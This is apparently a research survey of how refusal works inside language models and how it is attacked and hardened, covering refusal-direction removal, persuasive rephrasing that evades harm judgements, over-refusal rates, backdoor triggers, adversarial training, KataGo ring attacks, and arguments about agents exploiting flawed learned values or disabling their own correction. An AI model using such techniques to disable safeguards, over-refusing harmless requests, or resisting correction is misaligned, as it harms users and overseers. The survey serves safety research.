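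Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

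Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Correct and mistaken refusals rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialised ones.

Removing the direction for safety refusals had a less uniform effect. The models then rarely refused on safety grounds, but they still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety. This is better evidence for separate components than the similarity scores are, because those scores compare differences between averages, which also reflect how the kinds of request differ in topic.

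Over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests, seems to work differently again. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of a violent sentence. The direction for over-refusal varied from task to task, and its average similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests was only 0.41. Removing the direction for refusing harmful requests therefore suppressed correct refusals more than mistaken ones. This result comes from one model and five tasks.

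### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

To find out whether the direction represents harm or refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues used both kinds. They compared the model's activations on these requests, at two points in the text, with its activations in the ordinary cases, where it refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones.

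At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept it. At the last token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so harmful requests that it accepted were grouped with accepted harmless ones. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. According to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, its similarity to the refusal direction in Llama 2 is only about 0.1.

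Grouping alone doesn't settle the matter, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because the model's judgement of the harm might have changed by the second point. They therefore devised a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They gave the model a request, such as one for making a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. "No" sounds like a refusal, but in this test it means that the request is harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", as one would expect if that direction triggers words of refusal without changing the judgement.

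This fits the diagnosis that a model can represent a standard but tie it only weakly to its behaviour. Some attacks on safeguards lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. That signal still has some effect on behaviour, because adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request made models refuse it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, so a model can keep producing text that its own activations increasingly mark as harmful.

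*HARC* (2026) also finds the two directions, but reports that attacks can suppress both before the reply begins. If the harmfulness signal drops, the model's judgement has failed, so a stronger connection between judgement and refusal would not help.

### How robust the harm judgement is

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested both parts of this account on 15 models. To check whether the signals are really separate, they looked at requests on which two models, A and B, disagree. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that A's score is higher for a request that A refused than for one that A answered and B refused, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Their statistic is

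$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

The two models always make opposite decisions on these requests. If both scores measured the same property of the text, and A's score matched A's decisions 70% of the time, B's score would match B's decisions only 30% of the time, and the statistic would be 0. If each score matched its own model's decisions 70% of the time, the statistic would be 0.4.

The median was 0.04 at the end of the request, so the signal there predicts very little about what the particular model will do. The median was 0.23 just before the reply. A model's own probability of starting with a refusal scored 0.45. These results support the separation that Zhao and colleagues reported, although a tendency to refuse shared by all the models would also give a value of 0.

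The harm judgement did much worse on 2,248 requests that Mishra and colleagues had rephrased to make harmful ones sound more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. Each method in the table was allowed no more false alarms than the model's own refusals produced.

| Method | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Harmfulness signal at the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues' method | 23% |
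| Probe at the end of the request, 2,000 examples per class | 31% |
| Classifier using only word counts | 24% |
| Classifier using a general-purpose summary of the text | 33% |
| Signal just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40% |

The signal just before the reply did best, but it follows the model's decision, so it isn't an independent judgement. The signal at the end of the request is more independent, but it caught no more than a simple word-count classifier did. Persuasive framing weakened that signal in all 15 models.

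A probe trained on more examples stayed accurate on persuasively framed requests, where it clearly outperformed classifiers that saw only the text. The activations therefore seem to contain more accurate information about harm than the simple harmfulness direction captures, but this result does not show whether the model uses that information.

The study also raises a doubt about the cases in which a model recognises harm and complies. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, following Zhao and colleagues' method. They checked 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Some of the harmful requests counted as accepted in the original experiment may also have been refused, which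 would make the gap between judgement and behaviour look larger than it is.

### Why refusal is so concentrated

Much of the explanation may lie in how refusals begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B started its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model started with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

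Starting a reply with a refusal prevents most harmful answers even in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary writing that text that begins with a refusal normally goes on to refuse. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

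Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The probabilities differed a lot at the first few tokens and much less after that, which suggests that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Training rarely includes replies that start with harmful advice and then refuse. People hardly ever write such examples. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, almost none start badly. However, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method whose effect is still strong 100 tokens into a reply.

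Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, connects these repeated openings to the single direction. When a model trains on the first token of a refusal, the gradient pulls its final activations towards the output vector for that token, $w_r$, and away from the average of the tokens it currently expects:

$$-\nabla_h L = w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k.$$

If nearly every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, nearly every pull contains the same $w_r$, so thousands of requests about very different harms push the activations in much the same direction.

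Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions in a table of numbers divided by the squared strength of the strongest one. Ten equally strong directions give 10, and one dominant direction gives a value close to 1. Consider a table with a row for each training refusal and a column for each possible first token, with a 1 marking the token that the refusal starts with. The columns never overlap, so the squared strength of each direction is just the number of refusals that start with that token. With $N$ refusals and $c_k$ of them starting with token $k$, the stable rank is

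$$\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}.$$

The stable rank of a table of refusal openings is the number of refusals divided by the number that share the most common opening. If 80 refusals all start with "I", it is 80/80, or 1. If 60 start with "I" and the other 20 each start differently, there are 21 different openings, but the stable rank is 80/60, or about 1.3. If the 80 are spread evenly over 16 openings, it is 80/5, or 16. Adding a few unusual refusals to the data therefore hardly raises the stable rank.

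The lemma is exact only for this table, and the model's activations could behave differently. Labunets tested the idea on a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters. Across 60 requests, the shifts in activation that separate harmful requests from harmless ones had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. Labunets then trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared them once each refused about 60% of the time. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals.

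This is good evidence that openings matter, but not that they explain everything. The main direction of the training updates had a similarity of 0.56 to the refusal direction, so much of that direction must come from elsewhere. All the results come from one small model, and Labunets tested only the removal of a single direction. Comparing the model's training stages does support the general idea that safety training builds the control. The base model had no working refusal direction, but the model had one after the first stage of training on example replies.

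### Refusal after further training

If refusal depended on one fixed direction, protecting that direction should keep a model safe when developers train it for other work. Asif and Amiri's results suggest this. As they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a few harmful examples and it became more willing to comply, harmful requests activated the original refusal cone less, and the cone shifted.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a more complicated relationship. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. This alone made both models comply with more harmful requests, regardless of task order. The researchers then tried two remedies, both using 500 stored requests. One trained the model on good replies to these requests, including refusals.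 The other trained it to keep the original model's output probabilities. After training, the researchers measured each model's refusal direction again and removed it. The last column of the table shows how many refusals disappeared as a result.

| Model and training | Similarity to original refusal direction | Harmful requests answered | Refusals that depend on the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.00 | 52.1% | 42% |
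| Mistral, tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% | – |
| Mistral, with good replies | 0.72 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, with original outputs | 0.98 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama, original | 1.00 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.89 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, with good replies | 0.83 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, with original outputs | 0.99 | 4.9% | 71% |

(The missing figure is for a model that refused so rarely that the measure means little.)

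The refusal direction moved about as far in the Mistral model that became much less safe as in the one that became much safer. How far the direction moves is therefore a poor guide to how safely a model behaves. Asif and Amiri found that movement and harm rose together, but they studied training that pushed the model towards compliance.

After training on good replies, Llama refused every harmful request in the removal test, and removing its refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. Refusal may have spread over more directions, or moved to a layer where the researchers did not measure it. The refusal signal may also have become so strong that removing part of it left enough to trigger a refusal.

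None of these possibilities implies that the model understands harm better. The same training made Mistral refuse 66.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 13.0%. Training can therefore make refusal both harder to remove and less discriminating, so the difficulty of removing it doesn't measure how good the underlying standard is.

### From fragile refusal to fragile values

Removing a refusal direction tests the connection between a model's judgement and its reply. It doesn't show how good the judgement is, just as cutting an alarm's wire doesn't show how good its sensors are. To learn about the judgement, researchers have to check what is left of it after the removal.

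*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text were almost in their final form by the end of pretraining, before any safety training. Later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and did not change them after that. The base model had only a weak version of the refusal direction, with a similarity of 0.155. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements barely changed, from 75% to 73%.

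A further experiment tested what information refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of closely matched requests on which the model's moral verdicts differed, copied part of the activations from one request in each pair to the other, and measured how much of the full difference carried over. Copying 16 moral directions carried over 66% of the difference in moral judgement but only 24% of the difference in refusal. The harm direction alone had carried over 33% for refusal. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the model's information about right and wrong. However, with so few pairs, the gap between the two is statistically uncertain, and OLMo 3 seldom refuses requests.

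In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions transferred 85% of the difference in refusal and 79% of the difference in judgement. Removing the model's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but removing random directions did not. So the ease of switching off a model's refusals doesn't show whether they draw on a narrow cue or on much of its moral knowledge.

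Fragile refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model's values are fragile, but a robust concept of harm doesn't necessarily mean that they are robust either. A signal for harm only tracks whether a request is harmful, and a model could use it to avoid harm, to cause it or just to predict what people will say next.

Base models have not been trained to refuse and answer most harmful requests, yet they already represent much of what people find harmful. OLMo 3 had its moral directions before safety training began, and Llama 2's base model could continue a refusal sensibly once someone had started it. Predicting ordinary text requires such representations because the text includes crime reports, threats and sermons. When a probe detects a representation of harm in a chat model, that representation may therefore predate safety training.

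Better evidence of a value would come from choices in which refusing is not an option. For example, an agent could have two ways to finish a harmless task, one of which would hurt a bystander. If changing the harmfulness signal changed the agent's choice, the signal would be functioning partly as a value. Zhao and colleagues showed only that the signal affects refusals and answers to direct questions about harm.

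## Training language models against worst-case inputs

A model whose refusals depend on one narrow signal is easy to attack, so researchers have tried to harden language models by training them against attacks, as others did with image classifiers. If this training repairs what a model has learned, the model should resist new kinds of attack and still answer harmless requests, whereas if the training only fixes the specific failures it included, new kinds of attack should keep working. In practice, protection extends beyond the training attacks, but unevenly, and some of it seems to come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

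### Why the image recipe does not carry over

Adversarial training for images uses a gradient to change every pixel slightly. Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between two of them, so an attacker has to try many substitutions. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, a method that does this search during training, uses 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model), while ordinary refusal training uses one.

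As Rando and colleagues argue, prompts also have no good equivalent of the limit on how much an attack can change an image's pixels. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) treats prompts simply as triggers for harmful replies and doesn't require an attack to preserve their meaning.

Mistakes in judging the replies can also distort estimates of robustness. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a judge based on GPT-4o, and estimated by hand that in some cases most of the attacks it labelled successful had failed. This kind of mistake makes a model look less robust than it is. Weak attacks cause the opposite error. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that automatic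 attacks are worse than people at breaking language models, so tests based on them overestimate robustness.

### Perturbing activations during training

Latent adversarial training avoids the search through tokens by perturbing the model's activations, which can change by any small amount. Let $f_\theta$ turn a request $x$ into activations and $g_\theta$ turn those into a reply. In the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues introduced, each harmful request comes with a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

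$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

Training then adjusts the weights to lower $L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*), y)$, so that the model refuses despite the perturbation. A penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column also includes perturbations to the input embeddings.

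| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of requests reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of optimised token strings | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

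The perturbation training used none of these text attacks, so its protection did generalise. Sheshadri and colleagues found further evidence of this in models already trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. With the phrase present, a reward model scored one model's answers at −12.9 on average. Ordinary preference training raised this to −8.7, and adding perturbations raised it to +2.7, although the training never used the phrase.

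Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on removing knowledge are less encouraging. They trained models to forget hazardous facts about biology and hacking, then retrained them on two examples, up to 20 times. Retraining restored an average of 75% of the lost performance in models that had been trained to forget without perturbations, and 60% in those trained with them. Most of the knowledge had apparently survived the training to forget. The researchers say their results do not yet confirm that the method removes the mechanisms behind bad behaviour.

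### Simulating the loss of the refusal signal

Yu and colleagues found that four quite different text attacks all shifted activations away from the refusal direction. When they restored the signal to its usual strength, the attacks mostly stopped working. They therefore skipped the search for a worst case and trained models to refuse with the signal missing. If $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the method replaces the activations $h$ on a harmful request with

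$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top h$$

on a random share of training examples, and raises the probability of a refusal given $h'$. It recalculates the direction every four steps, because training moves it. Each cell below gives the figure before and after training.

| Model | Success of removing the direction | Success of reworded requests | Success of optimised strings | Harmless but alarming requests answered |
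|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% → 10.4% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 27.1% → 13.3% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% → 21.1% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 92.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% → 18.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 61.4% → 11.6% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than one point, and the method took about a tenth as much computation as latent adversarial training.

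The training also changed how Llama 3 responded when the direction was removed. The original model opened in a friendly tone and then gave harmful help. The retrained model often opened the same way but then refused, so its safety depended less on the first few words of its response.

Some attacks still worked, particularly those that pushed the model into Italian or slangy English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they suggest using more varied ones. Robustness to text attacks also did not guarantee robustness to removing the refusal direction. A version of Llama 3 that had gone through latent adversarial training still complied 45% of the time when that direction was removed.

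### What later tests found

The 2024 papers reported almost no increase in needless refusals. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested both methods in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* and found a large increase. The attack columns below give an average score for harmful compliance, from 0 to 100.

| Model and training | Optimised strings | Requests wrapped in code | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
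| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Simulated loss of refusal signal | 6.2 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Simulated loss of refusal signal | 5.7 | 18.7 | 29.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

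The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues added 150 harmless but alarming requests to the training data, taken from the same collection they later used to measure needless refusals. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will also resist more attacks, which may account for some of the gains on Llama 3. It can't explain all of the gains, though, because more refusals should also have helped against requests wrapped in code, where the older methods achieved little.

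Chen and colleagues blame a lack of variety, because both older methods construct one perturbation at a time, which tends to produce one kind of harmful reply. The new method searches for many perturbations together. It records the average shift that each one causes in a later layer as a column of a matrix, then maximises the sum of the matrix's singular values. This rewards large shifts in different directions. For example, two identical shifts of length 3 score about 4.2, while two shifts of that length at right angles score 6.

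On Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar perturbations worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked much better than training with one. Different perturbations led to role play, replies in other languages, or replies written as code. Training may therefore have helped against code-based attacks because the search had already produced that kind of failure. The method's lower rate of needless refusals is harder to attribute to the variety of perturbations, because Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 borderline requests from the same benchmark they used to test for such refusals.

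Hu and colleagues distinguish harmful prompts that are specific to one model from natural requests that would draw harmful replies from many models. This closely resembles the distinction between bugs and features. Adversarial training may stop an optimised string and still fail when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues train on varied natural prompts generated for each harmful reply, with perturbations added. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this method also worked well against most attacks, but it only lowered Qwen's score on requests wrapped in code from 23.3 to 19.4.

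*CHASE* (2026) reports that training a model against an attacker that had learned to rewrite requests by reinforcement learning, without templates, protected it from other families of attack better than training against fixed templates did. After three rounds, the attacks' average success had fallen by 76%. Even so, *CHASE* describes the resulting boundary between requests as a heuristic learned from the attacks.

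### How the training changes refusal inside the model

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that training Llama 2 7B with perturbations concentrated refusal in fewer directions. They used an earlier version of latent adversarial training, without target replies. Two directions accounted for about 54% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests in the original model, and about 74% after training.

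When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the trained model refused 17% of harmful requests and the original refused 20%, a difference within the margin of error. A model trained with perturbations to its input embeddings refused 38%. A model can therefore become more resistant to text attacks while its refusal mechanism remains just as easy to remove.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, deliberately train a model to spread refusal across several directions. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusal, remove it along with all earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. (Labunets pursues a similar goal by varying the refusal openings in the training data.) After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to 1%. In a comparison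 model trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, the share rose to 97%.

The 1% figure comes from new requests but under the same condition the model was trained in, so the text attacks are a better test. Across five models and six attacks, the average success rate was 1.6% with Coalson and Hong's method and 2.1% with latent adversarial training, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The methods differed more in how often they caused needless refusals. Llama 3 answered 92% of harmless requests that sound alarming, down from 98%, while the version with latent adversarial training answered 60%. This measure used only 50 requests, and Coalson and Hong had trained on others from the same collection.

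Two of the attacks weakened the first two directions by more than half but the next three by only 25 to 45%, which left some signal to trigger a refusal. However, a request that the model misclassifies as harmless would not activate any of the directions.

### Go programs retrained against their attackers

Go allows a cleaner test of whether fixes for known attacks also stop new ones, because the rules determine who has won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, although amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without computer help.

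Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added hand-made positions with such rings to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional design caused the vulnerability. They then trained attackers against each defended program.

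| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, more training | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
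| Nine rounds | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Defending against a fixed attack was easy. KataGo trained on the hand-made positions never lost to the original attacker, and after nine rounds it could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. To people, the new rings hardly differed from the old ones and were no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs still do not represent rings the way amateurs easily learn to.

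The program seems to judge whether stones are safe by a substitute standard that works in ordinary games, and the extra training seems to have patched that standard case by case. The training still helped, since the defended program could resist the separately trained attack by searching further ahead. More varied training might do better. The attackers took 18 times as much computation as the defence, which limited the number of rounds, and nearly all of them used some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also mention that a network combining convolutions with a transformer was more robust on ring positions, though still vulnerable.

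### Carlini's warning

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini tells alignment researchers to learn from a decade of failed attempts to defend image classifiers. The field had produced over 9,000 papers, yet accuracy under attack had levelled off on a problem that a five-year-old can solve. Many defences had only appeared to work. One, published at a leading security conference, seemed to make a classifier more accurate under attack. Carlini changed one character of the code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

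Carlini expects defences to be harder to check for language models than for image models. Checking an image defence takes about two days, but nobody knows how to check one for a language model, because there is no formal definition of a harmful reply and no good way to search through text. Carlini concedes that text may be easier to defend, since an attacker chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens at each of 1,000 positions instead of adjusting a million continuous values, but it would still be hard to know whether a defence had succeeded.

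This caution also applies to the low attack rates for recent language-model defences. Coalson and Hong reran three of their six attacks against each defended model, which is better than replaying old prompts, but those were still known attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues found by hand that an innocent-sounding conversation about history could get past their own defended Llama 3.

### A safer system and a more robust value

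A deployed system can also use separate classifiers to check requests and replies, which Coalson and Hong regard as complementary to training. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5% of harmful replies. Then 0.5% of attacks succeed if the two fail independently, but up to 5% succeed if they fail on the same requests. Some overlap is likely, since persuasive wording got past both the models' own refusals and a separate safety classifier in Mishra and colleagues' tests.

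In either case, the model still writes a harmful reply to 10% of attacks. The classifier changes what reaches the user, but not the model's weights or whatever standard they encode. The protection may disappear if someone runs the model without the classifier, or uses it as an agent whose harmful actions don't look like harmful text.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI draws a related distinction between making models robust and designing arrangements that tolerate vulnerable ones. In 2023 it preferred the second approach because it was more neglected, and gave only a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. A model with fragile values could meet that standard if the safeguards around it were good enough.

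The classifier's standard is also learned, so it can fail when someone searches for inputs that fool it. A model has no direct incentive to fool a classifier that only screens its finished replies, although its users may. Developers create that incentive if they train the model on the classifier's verdicts, as they do with a reward model's scores, or use the verdicts to choose between training runs. To find out whether the model's own standard has improved, researchers would have to test the model with the classifier switched off, on kinds of attack that its training did not produce, and compare versions that refuse harmless requests at the same rate.

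## Faces, maxima and agents that optimise a learned value

In most of the attacks described so far, a person or a training process searched for inputs that a model would misjudge. An agent that plans by scoring possible actions runs such a search itself, so it may carry out plans that its learned value scores too highly even when nobody is attacking it.

### The argument step by step

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay by Zack Davis, gives a short version of this worry, which breaks down into four steps:

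1. A learned value ranks ordinary plans correctly.
2. It ranks some unusual plans much too high.
3. A strong optimiser looks through a huge range of plans for the highest score, and the plan it finds will probably be unusual.
4. The optimiser will therefore probably choose a plan that the value overrates.

Adversarial examples are good evidence that learned standards can be right on ordinary inputs and badly wrong on unusual ones. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent would search for those inputs, because in most of the experiments someone other than the agent ran the search.

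The argument also depends on the errors being large and upward, because an agent that underrated every strange plan would only avoid such plans. Suppose an agent compares equally good plans, and its scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score is then overrated by 0.85 on average if there are three plans, by 3.2 if there are a thousand, and by 4.9 if there are a million. This effect, called the optimiser's curse, grows slowly with the number of plans when errors are normal, and it does no harm here because all the plans are equally good. Rare errors far larger than a normal distribution would produce are more worrying, and the gibberish that outscored GPT-5 by 26 points shows that learned scores can contain them.

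Finally, the overrated plan has to be harmful. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by Gleave and McLean of FAR.AI, gives the example of a self-driving car that gets +1 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing. By mistake, it also gets +3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. A car that exploits this error is a nuisance but doesn't kill anyone. We can learn almost nothing about how harmful an agent's overrated plans would be from experiments that count wrong labels or high-scoring gibberish.

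### Yudkowsky's prediction and Christiano's reply

The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether better training would remove these errors. Christiano hoped to train capable and safe systems on human judgements, with AI systems helping to supervise their successors. Yudkowsky replied that training would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function the system learned, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but that the system gets wrong. He predicted that when people tried to build general AI with machine learning, nobody would have a competitive training method that avoided squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. He also thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

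Christiano's best guess, quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, was that a network needs more capacity and data to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to classify most pictures correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

Later results on small changes to images fit Christiano's guess fairly well. Larger networks and more data have made classifiers much more robust, and Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robustness will level off at roughly the human level.

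But the computation they estimate for reaching that level is impractically large even for tiny images, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about realistic amounts of computing power. Robust networks are also still less accurate than standard ones on ordinary inputs, which matters for a prediction about competitive methods.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Christiano's was about small changes to natural images, given enough resources, while Yudkowsky's was about anything a powerful intelligence could find, given realistic resources. The image results so far are compatible with both. They support the claim that learned functions are wrong on some unusual inputs, but don't show whether this will remain true of much more capable systems.

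Christiano also doubted that a safe system has to match human judgement everywhere. Developers can keep training a system on whatever strange inputs it produces, so that it makes only a limited number of mistakes over time. The serious danger is then an irreversible mistake, such as the system disabling the process meant to correct it. A system could avoid such mistakes by keeping well away from anything irreversible, without needing to know exactly where the boundary lies.

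The Go experiments give the first half of this reply mixed support. Retraining protected KataGo against attackers it had already played, but much less reliably against a new one. The image experiments are barely relevant to the second half, because they treat all wrong labels alike and give the network no cautious option. The second half may also be wrong to treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate task. If people use an AI system for something as large as preventing a nuclear war, many small misjudgements in the same direction could add up to a disaster, even though none looks irreversible.

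### Davis and Fort on the image evidence

In 2024, Davis thought the newer evidence somewhat favoured Christiano. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a classifier of handwritten digits that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained against attacks. To fool it, an attacker mostly had to make changes meaningful to people, such as deleting part of a 9's loop to make it a 7 or a 4, though some meaningless specks remained in the attacked pictures. Davis combined this with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks also sway people, and tentatively concluded that better and perhaps more expensive methods could iron out the squiggles.

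Stanislav Fort draws a gloomier lesson, calling the problem of adversarial attacks in computer vision "a baby version of general AI alignment" in the title of a 2024 post. In a later paper, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli draw the same lesson from the meaningless pictures that even robust networks confidently label.

Davis's evidence comes from slightly altered pictures, and Fort's from the set of all possible pictures. An agent looking for the best plan isn't limited to small changes, so Fort's evidence is closer to what the optimisation argument needs. But it covers too wide a range of inputs, because an agent's actions could never produce nearly all arbitrary arrangements of matter, just as a camera will never photograph most arrangements of pixels. Neither body of evidence establishes how many overrated outcomes an agent could still bring about.

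Adversarial training also needs the right answers for altered inputs. Developers can assume that a slightly altered cat is still a cat, but they have no similar rule for plans.

### Whether networks leave out the nose

Yudkowsky argued in an essay that value is fragile. If someone wrote down everything people care about but left out boredom, the best future by that standard might be a single perfect moment repeated over and over. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this shows only what happens when one part of a value is missing altogether. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but networks trained on photographs hardly ever generate a face without one.

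Grace shows eight computer-generated faces, not selected for quality, and all of them look normal. The only bad failure Grace remembers was a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might similarly leave out boredom. A network that learns from many examples makes different mistakes, which may be much smaller. If AI systems learned values as well as they learn faces, the remaining differences from human values might be no larger than the differences between people's values.

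Critics answered that the right comparison is with the picture that a classifier rates as the most face-like of all, and that this picture doesn't look human. Defenders replied that nobody makes faces that way. An image generator of the kind that Grace used turns a list of random numbers into a picture. If someone sets all of these numbers to zero, their most probable value, the result is an ordinary face. (The most probable numbers need not give the most probable picture, but the point about normal use stands.)

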